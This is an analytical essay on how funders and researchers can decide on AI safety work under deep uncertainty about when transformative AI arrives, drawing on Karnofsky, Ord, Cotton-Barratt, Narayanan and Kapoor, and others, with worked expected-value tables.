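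If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, work that takes ten years and starts immediately has a 60% chance of being ready in time, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. Starting five years later lowers that chance to 46%. If the forecast is instead a bell curve centred 40 years away with a standard deviation of 10 years, the same delay lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 99.4%. In that case, the delay could easily be worth it if the funder learns something useful in those five years.

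Another reader objected that people can study AI but can't learn anything about the next roll of a die. As someone else explained, Garrabrant was describing a kind of uncertainty, not recommending passivity. But the reader did identify the model's main assumption, which is that each roll is independent of the last. If researchers can learn from AI's progress, the yearly chance should change and the forecast should eventually get closer.

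### Which work should come early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Toby Ord, 2014) made the best case from this period for delaying some of the work. Ord called the main problem with starting early nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. People who start later know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

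He did not conclude that people should do nothing in the meantime. Some kinds of work gain value by coming early.

| Kind of work | Effect of timing | Best time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which problems to work on | A correction saves more wasted effort the sooner it comes | Early |
| Training people and improving organisations | People have longer to use the new skills | Early |
| Raising money and recruiting | Growth can compound until it levels off | Early |
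| Research on a specific risk | Later researchers know better what they need to solve | Mostly late |

Ord guessed that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might dilute the movement's values or make it collapse. He thought early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. This kind of work is also less exposed to nearsightedness, because money, influence and general skills remain useful if the danger turns out to be different from what people expected.

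Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, so adding researchers at the last minute may not speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this effect, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also accepted that some early research helps people find out whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility and attracts donors. One reader argued that interesting research is also better at attracting researchers than talk about doing research, which attracts people who like to talk.

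Ord's essay weakens the case for early technical work much more than the case for building a field, which was a large part of what Karnofsky wanted to fund. But Ord based his timetable on the median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040 and 2050, and inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The same survey gave a 10% chance of AI arriving by a much earlier date. If it arrived that early, ten years of recruiting followed by decades of research would be the wrong plan. Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines*, starts from uncertainty about the date instead.

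### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* reports that some people saw it as partly such an alarm, because it made the public more aware of what AI could do and many more people then turned to safety. Earlier milestones proposed as signals had passed without persuading most observers that AGI was close.

Forecasts changed too. In September 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). By the following April, a post on the forum LessWrong was titled "Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10". The 50% date in AI Impacts' surveys also moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023. Cotra had already moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 before ChatGPT came out. A forecast for Garrabrant's die could not have changed like this,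 so forecasters evidently thought they had learned something.

Officials and company leaders also began to speak differently about AI's risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had been one of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

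This is hard to reconcile with the part of Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment. He had expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publicly dismissing fears about AI until the end. Some did, including Yann LeCun at Meta, but by mid-2023 people who worried openly about AI could cite the leaders of three of the best-known laboratories. Grace had suggested in 2021 that an announcement by a respected figure might work more like an alarm than any technical advance would, and the statement of May 2023 fits that description fairly well.

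Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about whether experts would come to agree. In 2017 he predicted that sceptics would keep pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems have since learned to do both, and experts still disagree about how near AGI is. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would begin improving itself in a rapid loop within 2 to 10 years, while the researchers it was responding to expected much slower change. Two people who took ChatGPT as a signal could therefore have drawn very different conclusions about what to do next.

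A rise in attention also doesn't show that the signal came early enough. If AGI arrives in 2030, ChatGPT gave about seven years of warning, and a field that takes ten years to build, started then, would be ready roughly three years late. If AGI arrives in 2038, the field would be ready about five years early. Attention can also shorten the remaining time, because a product that alarms some people will persuade others to invest.

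Some responses take much less time than others. The British government held the Bletchley Park summit within a year of ChatGPT's release. A student who saw ChatGPT and began a five-year doctorate in AI safety in the autumn of 2023 would finish in 2028.

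## Acting on a probability that nobody can measure well

Nobody in 2016 could measure the chance of transformative AI within 20 years in the way that an insurer measures the chance of a car accident. People who wanted to start work anyway relied on claims of three very different strengths:

- Transformative AI within 20 years can't be ruled out.
- Its probability is not tiny. It might be a few per cent, but it is nothing like one in a million.
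- Its probability is at least 10%.

Almost anyone can accept that early arrival can't be ruled out, but that justifies very little, since nobody can rule out an alien invasion either. The claim that the probability isn't tiny may justify a cheap precaution. Only the claim that it is at least 10% clearly justifies the invented $100 million programme, which has an action threshold of 4%. People may defend the easy claim that early arrival can't be ruled out, then act as though they had established a probability of at least 10%.

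### What OpenAI's evidence supported

In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, told a conference that his organisation had reviewed six years of progress in AI and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), his main reason was that deep learning had repeatedly overcome barriers that people called insurmountable. The error rate on a standard image-labelling test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. A common score for English-to-French translation had risen from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018, and programs had beaten professional players at Go and the video game Dota 2.

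His colleague Greg Brockman had made a similar case to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that summer. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), he emphasised computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase, while Moore's law would have given only a 12-fold one. He expected the trend to continue. He did not know whether more computing power and modest improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI or whether another breakthrough would be needed, and thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

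This is good evidence against dismissing early AGI. If people have repeatedly been wrong when they were sure a method would fail, they should be less sure about the next thing. But neither man's published case included a probability, and their evidence does not supply one. People who give AGI a 2% chance within 20 years and people who give it 60% can agree that overconfidence is unwise. Sutskever's examples were also problems that researchers had already overcome. They were still struggling with reasoning, abstraction and learning from unlabelled data, and a fair estimate would have to count those too.

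The trend in computing power is also incomplete evidence, because nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need. Nor could the trend continue at the same rate for long without enormous spending. Doubling every 3.5 months for another five years would multiply the computing power used by about 140,000. If computing became cheaper only at the pace of Moore's law, about tenfold over those five years, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have cost about $14 billion in 2023. No single run in 2023 cost anywhere near that much.

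OpenAI's evidence therefore supported the claim that the probability was not tiny. To reach 10%, a listener needed another source, such as a survey or the kind of private discussion that Karnofsky had relied on. But Synced quotes Vincent Müller, the philosopher who had polled AI experts with Bostrom, as saying that with stakes so high, even a 3% possibility is "entirely sufficient to motivate the research". That is true of research with a threshold below 3%, but not of the programme with a threshold of 4%.

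### Ng and Brooks on the other side

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars combines a claim about dates with a claim about the usefulness of working on the problem now. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". In the formula for the action threshold, this amounts to saying that r, the share of the risk that a programme would remove, is close to zero. If so, the programme would be a waste of money even if the chance of early arrival were 10%. Fortune (2016) reports that Ng didn't object to committees studying the question but didn't want to be on one.

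Ng's evidence about dates was weaker. He saw no realistic path from current software to a machine that turns evil, and said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation systems, for example, had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so people must learn in some other way. This is a good reason to think that something was missing in 2015, but not that it would take centuries to find. Karnofsky also thought that transformative AI might need up to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, and he still estimated the probability at 10%. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, Ng did not answer directly. Karnofsky worried mainly about misuse and accidents, which don't require an AI to be sentient or malicious.

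Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made a more detailed case. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) accepted that AGI was possible in principle but thought people were "far, far further away" from understanding how to build it than many commentators believed. He later guessed a date in an informal survey of 18 of the people the writer Martin Ford interviewed for a book. According to Packt, the book's publisher, the guesses for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2029, by Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, by Brooks, and at least three were 2038 or earlier.

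Three of Brooks's arguments bear directly on the kind of evidence that OpenAI would use a year later:

- **Performance is not competence.** A person who can tell that a photo shows people playing Frisbee also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 knew none of this, so a low error rate said little about their general ability.
- **Exponential trends stop.** The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because 160 was already enough for almost anyone's music.
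- **Breakthroughs do not arrive on a schedule.** Deep learning took thirty years to succeed and nobody predicted when it would. Brooks called it an isolated event, and knew of no law that says how often such events occur.

The first two arguments are fair criticisms of anyone who infers a date from a benchmark score or a graph of computing power. The third favours late dates less than Brooks seems to have thought, because if nobody can predict the next breakthrough, nobody can be confident that it is far away. His argument fits a constant yearly chance rather well, and under that assumption even a distant median leaves a noticeable probability in the near term. If the median is 2200, for example, the chance within the first 20 years is about 7%.

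AI systems can now answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees. They can also understand a page of computer code better than a student one month into a first programming course, which Brooks said in 2017 that no program could do. AI has since overcome these two barriers, which are of the kind Sutskever had in mind, but that doesn't mean the evidence in 2018 justified a particular probability.

Brooks also thought people badly underestimated how long new technology takes to spread. A German team drove an autonomous van 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987, and thirty years later self-driving cars were still not in general use. He regularly saw factories using decades-old equipment. Slow adoption matters less for Karnofsky's estimate, because his detailed definition counts AI as transformative once it is able to do most paid work at a competitive cost, even if employers haven't adopted it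 yet. It would still delay many of the effects and give people more time to respond.

### Pascal's mugging

Brooks complained that when he questioned fears of AGI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He thought such arguments treated AI as magic, with no limits and no way to refute any claim about it. Expected value arguments raise a similar worry, because if someone can assume an outcome as bad as they like, even a tiny probability can seem to justify action.

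Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The best-known version is a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

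The trick works because the mugger names the reward after hearing the probability, so if Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger would have offered more. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols can describe a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers high. A rule that judges a claim less likely the longer its description will hardly penalise such a number, so it won't make bigger promises less believable in proportion to their size. He did not have a satisfactory solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. Some readers thought the promise gives no reason to pay, because a mugger might just as easily do the opposite of what he says. Another warned that anyone who takes such threats seriously will soon receive many more of them.

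It would be a mistake to conclude that the probability of early transformative AI is high enough to act on just because nobody can prove that it is very low. Karnofsky had criticised arguments of this kind before, including arguments for spending money on AI risk. In a 2011 post for GiveWell, he had responded to Pascal's mugging by proposing to give less weight to poorly grounded estimates of expected value. He therefore had to explain in 2016 why his own estimate was different.

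One reason he gave was that his organisation had looked at the question from every angle it could find, and the investigation could have produced a lower number. He also thought he could tell probabilities around 10% apart, which nobody can do with one in a quadrillion and one in a quintillion. As evidence, he said he gave 5% or less to the stem-cell meat and the cancer drug, though someone who hadn't investigated might think them about as likely as transformative AI.

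These examples make it less likely that he was giving 10% to anything he couldn't rule out. They don't show that his numbers were accurate, because he published no record of how often the events he gave 5% or 10% happened. And someone who can tell 5% from 10% in general might not be able to for transformative AI. But he was clearly not in Pascal's position, because he made his estimate before any calculation of the stakes, and nobody could raise it by describing a worse catastrophe.

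The invented programme pays off only if transformative AI arrives, it would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and the programme prevents that catastrophe. With the numbers used earlier, the chance of all three is 10% × 5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. A critic could argue that this is the probability to look at, not 10%. It is small, but people routinely pay for protection against risks of this size, and it is 250 billion times the probability in Bostrom's dialogue. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on catastrophic risks to voting, where one person also has a small chance of making a large difference. It also says that people sometimes misuse the term for any argument with high stakes, whatever the probability.

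No sharp line separates the two kinds of case, however. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic, and persuades Pascal to buy him a pint. Someone who multiplies 1 in 40,000 by the value of all future generations is closer to this Pascal's position than someone who multiplies it by $10 trillion.

### Deep uncertainty

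Karnofsky's answer still leaves a range of possible probabilities. Policy analysts have a name for this situation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces interact
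- the probabilities to put into the model
- how to value the possible outcomes

AI in 2016 met all three conditions. Researchers disagreed about whether transformative AI would take a few general algorithms or many specialised ones, they gave widely different probabilities, and nobody had settled how to count future generations.

Lempert and colleagues argue that under such conditions, a policy designed for the best-guess future may fail if something else happens. They recommend a robust strategy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. (Karnofsky used "robust" differently, for an estimate that more investigation would probably not change much.) They use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search for ones in which a proposed strategy does badly.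 The strategies that pass this test are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information comes in.

A funder deciding on one programme can do something similar by hand.

### Four rules applied to one decision

Suppose reasonable people disagree about only one number for the invented programme, the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and put it anywhere from 1% to 30%. As before, a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion and has a 5% chance of happening if transformative AI arrives, so the expected loss without the programme is $500 billion times the chance of arrival. The programme reduces that expected loss by 0.5% but costs $100 million.

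| Chance of arrival within 20 years | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with the programme, including its cost | Net gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $5.075 billion | –$75 million |
| 4% | $20 billion | $20 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $50 billion | $49.85 billion | $150 million |
| 30% | $150 billion | $149.35 billion | $650 million |

The funder could use any of four rules.

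**Use a best guess.** If the best guess is 10%, acting has an expected net gain of $150 million, so the funder should act.

One rule is to **minimise the worst expected loss**. The worst case is a 30% chance of arrival, whether or not the funder pays for the programme. At that probability, the expected loss is $149.35 billion with the programme and $150 billion without it, so under this rule the funder should pay for it.

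**Minimising the largest regret** means the funder should act. Regret here is the amount by which a choice falls short of the better option. The largest regret is $75 million if the funder acts and the true probability is 1%, compared with $650 million if the funder does nothing and the true probability is 30%.

One rule is to choose an option only if it is better at every probability in the range. Acting is worse than doing nothing at 1% and better at 30%, so the rule supports neither option.

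Three of the rules give the same answer here mainly because the range extends so far above 4%. With a range from 1% to 6%, they can give different answers. The worst expected loss is still slightly lower with the programme, at $29.95 billion against $30 billion. But the largest regret is $75 million from acting and $50 million from doing nothing. A funder who minimises the largest regret would therefore not act, and neither would one who relies on a best guess of 3%.

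Each of these rules has a weakness. Minimising the worst expected loss depends only on the top of the range, so anyone who can get a far-fetched high estimate into the range can control the decision, a little like Pascal's mugger. In this example, minimising regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range as the best guess, and there may be no good reason to choose the midpoint. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord makes a more general complaint about regret. He thinks people avoid long projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives first and makes the work useless, even though the project may still have been the best choice in expectation.

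Now suppose everyone agrees that the probability is at least 10%, so that the range is 10% to 30%.

| Rule | Verdict if the range is 1% to 30% | Verdict if the range is 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Use a best guess | Act, if the guess is 10% | Act, whatever the guess |
| Minimise the worst expected loss | Act | Act |
| Minimise the largest regret | Act | Act |
| Require acting to be better throughout the range | No verdict | Act |

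With a floor of 10%, acting gains at least $150 million at every probability in the range. If the funder trusts that floor, and it is above the action threshold, the funder can decide to act without a best guess, an upper limit or a choice between the rules. This is why a statement such as "at least 10%" can be more useful than a median date. The exact probability would still matter for other choices, such as whether to spend $100 million or $1 billion.

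The 10% floor settles the matter only if people also trust the threshold. If the programme might remove between 0.1% and 0.5% of the risk, the threshold could be anything from 20% down to 4%, so the floor may fall below it. The strictest rule then fails to settle the matter again, even though nobody disputes the floor.

### How much trust the floor needs

Karnofsky was only fairly confident of the 10% floor, and the 1% floor that he trusted more is well below the programme's 4% threshold. But a funder who is willing to average the two figures does not have to be sure of the higher one. If the funder gives 10% a one in three chance of being the right figure and 1% a two in three chance, the weighted average is exactly 4%. A funder who gives 10% a higher chance than that should act. If the alternative to 10% is zero instead of 1%, the chance needed rises only to 40%.

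This calculation puts a probability on a probability, and some people think such numbers have no proper basis. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about a different probability, the chance that AI causes human extinction. They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail.

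The first way to estimate the probability is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do. But extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened before. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

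The second way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts by combining theory with past observations. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

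That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. They gave these chances of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

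The participants hardly changed their minds, and the reasons they gave read to Narayanan and Kapoor like the speculation of ordinary people.

A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these forecasts.

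The argument about track records applies least to Karnofsky's floor, because it depends on the probabilities being very small and his was 10%. If somebody gives 100 unrelated events a 10% chance each and only one happens, the exaggeration is obvious, since a calibrated forecaster would get a result that low only about once in 3,000 times. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast clear milestones in AI. They doubt forecasts of AGI because forecasters either leave it vague or define it too narrowly. For example, they agreed with the 96% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave human–machine parity by 2040, but thought it meant little because the question was about graduate exams. Karnofsky's definition is far more demanding, but he admitted that it leaves plenty of room for judgement.

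The lack of similar events is a bigger problem for the floor, because it left Karnofsky relying mainly on the private judgement of six researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their method and evidence clearly enough for others to judge, but in his post Karnofsky could do this only for his method.

Their objection is strongest against the threshold. Much of the disagreement in the tournament was about how likely powerful AI is to cause a disaster, which affects q in the formula, not p. If q is 1% instead of 5%, the invented programme's threshold rises from 4% to 20%, and a 10% floor is no longer enough.

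### Who has to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs to justify its actions to the public, and should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation that spends its own money on research does not restrict anyone's freedom, so their argument was not aimed at what Karnofsky did in 2016, though it would apply to a government that used his 10% estimate to justify a restrictive law.

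They recommended that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates of the risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This is close to the rule that acting must be better throughout the range, if the range starts at about zero. The invented programme fails that test because it loses $100 million if transformative AI never comes. It would pass if it also produced at least $100 million of other benefits, for example by making existing AI systems more reliable.

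Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* took the same approach further. They predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, much as electricity did, and favored making society more resilient over trying to control the technology. Their expectation of slow change is also a forecast, based partly on how slowly earlier technologies spread. They had considered past cases like these a poor guide to extinction, but such cases are probably a better guide to how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

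Some critics replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had applied their doubts to only one side. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody could estimate the risk, and why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in advance by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. They therefore thought it fair to examine the reasons estimates might be too high more closely than the reasons they might be too low.

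Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful to policymakers even for rare or unique events. They let people keep track of who forecasts AI progress well, and they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. A track record on extinction questions will take decades to build, but forecasts about AI's abilities over the next year or two can be scored fairly soon.

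A broader reply is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. A funder who cares only about expected value, accepts the 4% threshold and still turns the programme down is acting as though the chance of arrival were below 4%. Refusing to name a number doesn't avoid this, because the funder still has to decide whether to fund the programme. This is a good answer to anyone who treats "nobody knows" as a reason to assume zero, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject expected value as the test for this kind of law. A government can decline to restrict AI because it lacks a justification that the public could accept, without believing that the risk is low. But when a rule doesn't settle what to do, the government has to choose on other grounds, and it needs to justify leaving things as they are too.

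In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said his best summary of when AGI will arrive is "we don't know". He could imagine a minister taking that as permission to assume any date within the credible range, and he warned officials against doing so. He compared the minister to the leaders of a town near a volcano that some experts say could erupt within a year and others say will take ten years or more. The leaders should prepare for both possibilities instead of simply picking the later date. They need an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, which is too soon to build anything, and they should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case they have ten years.

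## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

The leaders of Ord's volcano town know they need both an evacuation plan and earthworks, but they still have to divide a budget between them. A funder has the same problem once the chance of early transformative AI is above the action threshold. The invented $100 million programme, with its 4% threshold, is worth starting at a probability of either 10% or 50%, but its expected net gain is $150 million at 10% and $1.15 billion at 50%. A funder who believed the probability was 50% would probably want a much larger programme, and less work that takes thirty years to finish.

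### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a given scenario occurs. A scenario's priority is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 90% chance of arriving later. Suppose also that a dollar spent preparing for early arrival does five times as much good, if AI comes early, as a dollar spent preparing for late arrival does if AI comes late. Early arrival then has a weight of 10% × 5, or 0.5, and late arrival has a weight of 0.9. Dividing effort in proportion to these weights gives early arrival 0.5 out of 1.4, or 36%. If the ratio is ten instead of five, its share is 53%.

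| Leverage of early-arrival work, relative to late | Early arrival's share of the weight at a 10% chance | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 33% |
| The same | 10% | 50% |
| Five times | 36% | 83% |
| Ten times | 53% | 91% |

How these shares translate into a budget depends on how quickly returns diminish. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder should put everything into the scenario with the larger weight. At a 10% chance of early arrival, that means late arrival if the leverage is five and early arrival if it is ten, so a modest change in the leverage estimate would move all the money. In practice, the first ten researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the ten who join after a thousand others, and such diminishing returns favour funding both scenarios. Suppose the leverage is five. If each doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same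 benefit, the best split matches the weights, and early arrival should get 36%. If benefits instead grow with the square root of spending, returns diminish more slowly and early arrival should get 24%.

The leverage figure here has to be based on equal funding for both scenarios. If someone raises it because few people work on early arrival and then also applies diminishing returns, they count that neglect twice.

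Most donors are also small compared with the field. If the best share for early-arrival work is 36% and the field spends only 20%, a new donor should give entirely to that work until the field reaches 36%. A donor who copied the ideal split would correct the imbalance more slowly.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The most explicit treatment of this question from the period was *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. It compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with safety work aimed at arrival in 20 to 70 years.

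His argument starts from ignorance about how hard the safety problem is. It might take 100 years of one researcher's time, or 100,000. If each tenfold step in difficulty is about equally likely, increasing the total work from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds as much chance of success as increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000. One more year of work is then worth a tenth as much on a problem that will receive ten times as much work in total. If AI arrives late, people will have had more decades to work on safety, in a richer world that may be giving the problem more attention, so each year of work done today will matter less.

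Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios to get the value of early-arrival work relative to late-arrival work. He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate these ratios, along with a fourth for his second model.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present-day work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
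| Total work the problem will eventually receive, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, late to early (second model only) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so early-arrival work comes out about three times as valuable.

That model assumes that work done today does not attract further work. The second assumes that each field grows exponentially because existing work draws people in. Someone who makes a field 1% bigger today leaves it 1% bigger whenever AI arrives, and that 1% is worth the same at any date. In this model, the only advantage of early-arrival work is that its field is smaller, so the same effort adds a larger percentage. The calculation becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes late-arrival work about one and a half times as valuable.

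Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions to widen the gap between the two answers, and expected the truth to lie between them. He weakly favoured more work on early arrival. He was more confident that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either could be worth more than an ordinary one in the other. He also suspected that people avoid early-arrival work because it will probably look wasted afterwards, even if it was a sensible bet.

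The choice also depends on the near-term probability. If the other medians are right, the first model favours early-arrival work when more than about 6% of the probability over the 70 years falls in the first 20. In the second model, the threshold is 25%. Karnofsky's 10% falls between the two, so two people who both accept it could choose opposite priorities if one is thinking of the research a new recruit will do and the other of the people that recruit will bring in.

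### Ord's broad timelines

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, unlike in his 2014 timetable, Ord asks people to plan for the whole range of possible dates. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

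He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Even forecasters known for short timelines, such as Kokotajlo, have wide distributions. Well-informed people from different fields also disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. When two experts disagree, each should expect the other to have the better view about half the time.

In the essay, Ord describes a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting the next year. He advises hedging in such cases, which for AI means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. He thought governments, universities and civil society were doing far too little of this, but suspected that people already working on AI risk might be doing too much, in effect betting on early arrival. Under the weighting rule, a leverage of five would justify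 hedging by giving 36% of effort to a scenario with a 10% chance, while giving it 95% would require a leverage of about 170.

Late arrival also calls for different work, because the world will have changed. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as when Ord wrote. For 2035, we probably can't assume either. A financial crash might have ruined the current leading companies. American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main chip supplier. Unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. People who had warned about AI might also have lost credibility after so many years without the changes they predicted.

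Ord therefore advises people to be more open to plans that would fail under present conditions and less keen on plans tailored to those conditions. He thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and should spend less time on the daily news about which laboratory is ahead.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Some of the most valuable projects produce little for the first few years. Ord's examples include founding a research field, completing a doctorate and writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he hesitated to write another because he thought AI might arrive first. He later decided he had worried too much about this. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he thinks the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. That chance therefore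 reduces the book's expected value by about 20%.

This calculation accounts for probability but not leverage. Suppose the alternative to the book is a quick project that does five times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. Considering only the chance that the book is finished too late, the book is the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the quick project when AI arrives later. Including leverage raises this threshold to 2.25 times. Ord recognises that direct work on AI safety may have an extra advantage while few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

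Ord still thinks many slow projects would pass. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it was not that uncommon for a long project to achieve ten times as much as the short-term alternatives. Such a project would still be the right choice unless the quick one had a leverage above 36. His evidence is mostly a few successes. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Allan Dafoe described AI governance to him about ten years ago, Ord did not know what the phrase meant, and hundreds of people now work in the field. These cases show that a tenfold gain is possible, but somebody choosing a project also needs to know how many similar organisations and fields never grew.

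Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

### Greenblatt's case for concentrating on early arrival

In the online discussion of the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Ord that people should have broad distributions but thought most of them should still focus on early arrival. He also expects AI sooner than Ord does. According to Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay published by Coefficient Giving, Greenblatt's views imply roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031.

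Much of Greenblatt's case for focusing on early arrival is that each person's work would have more effect. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and those working on it can aim more precisely because they probably already know which companies, methods and governments will matter. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove, and that people reason better about things that are close and concrete.

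He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. This difference could favor early-arrival work even for someone who gives early arrival a low weight. The table assumes that late-arrival work is useless if AI arrives early. It shows how much benefit early-arrival work must produce if AI arrives late, as a share of what late-arrival work would produce, to be the better use of the next dollar.

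| Leverage of early-arrival work | Carry-over needed at a 10% chance of early arrival | At a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same as late-arrival work | 89% | 75% |
| Twice as high | 78% | 50% |
| Five times as high | 44% | None |
| Ten times as high | None | None |

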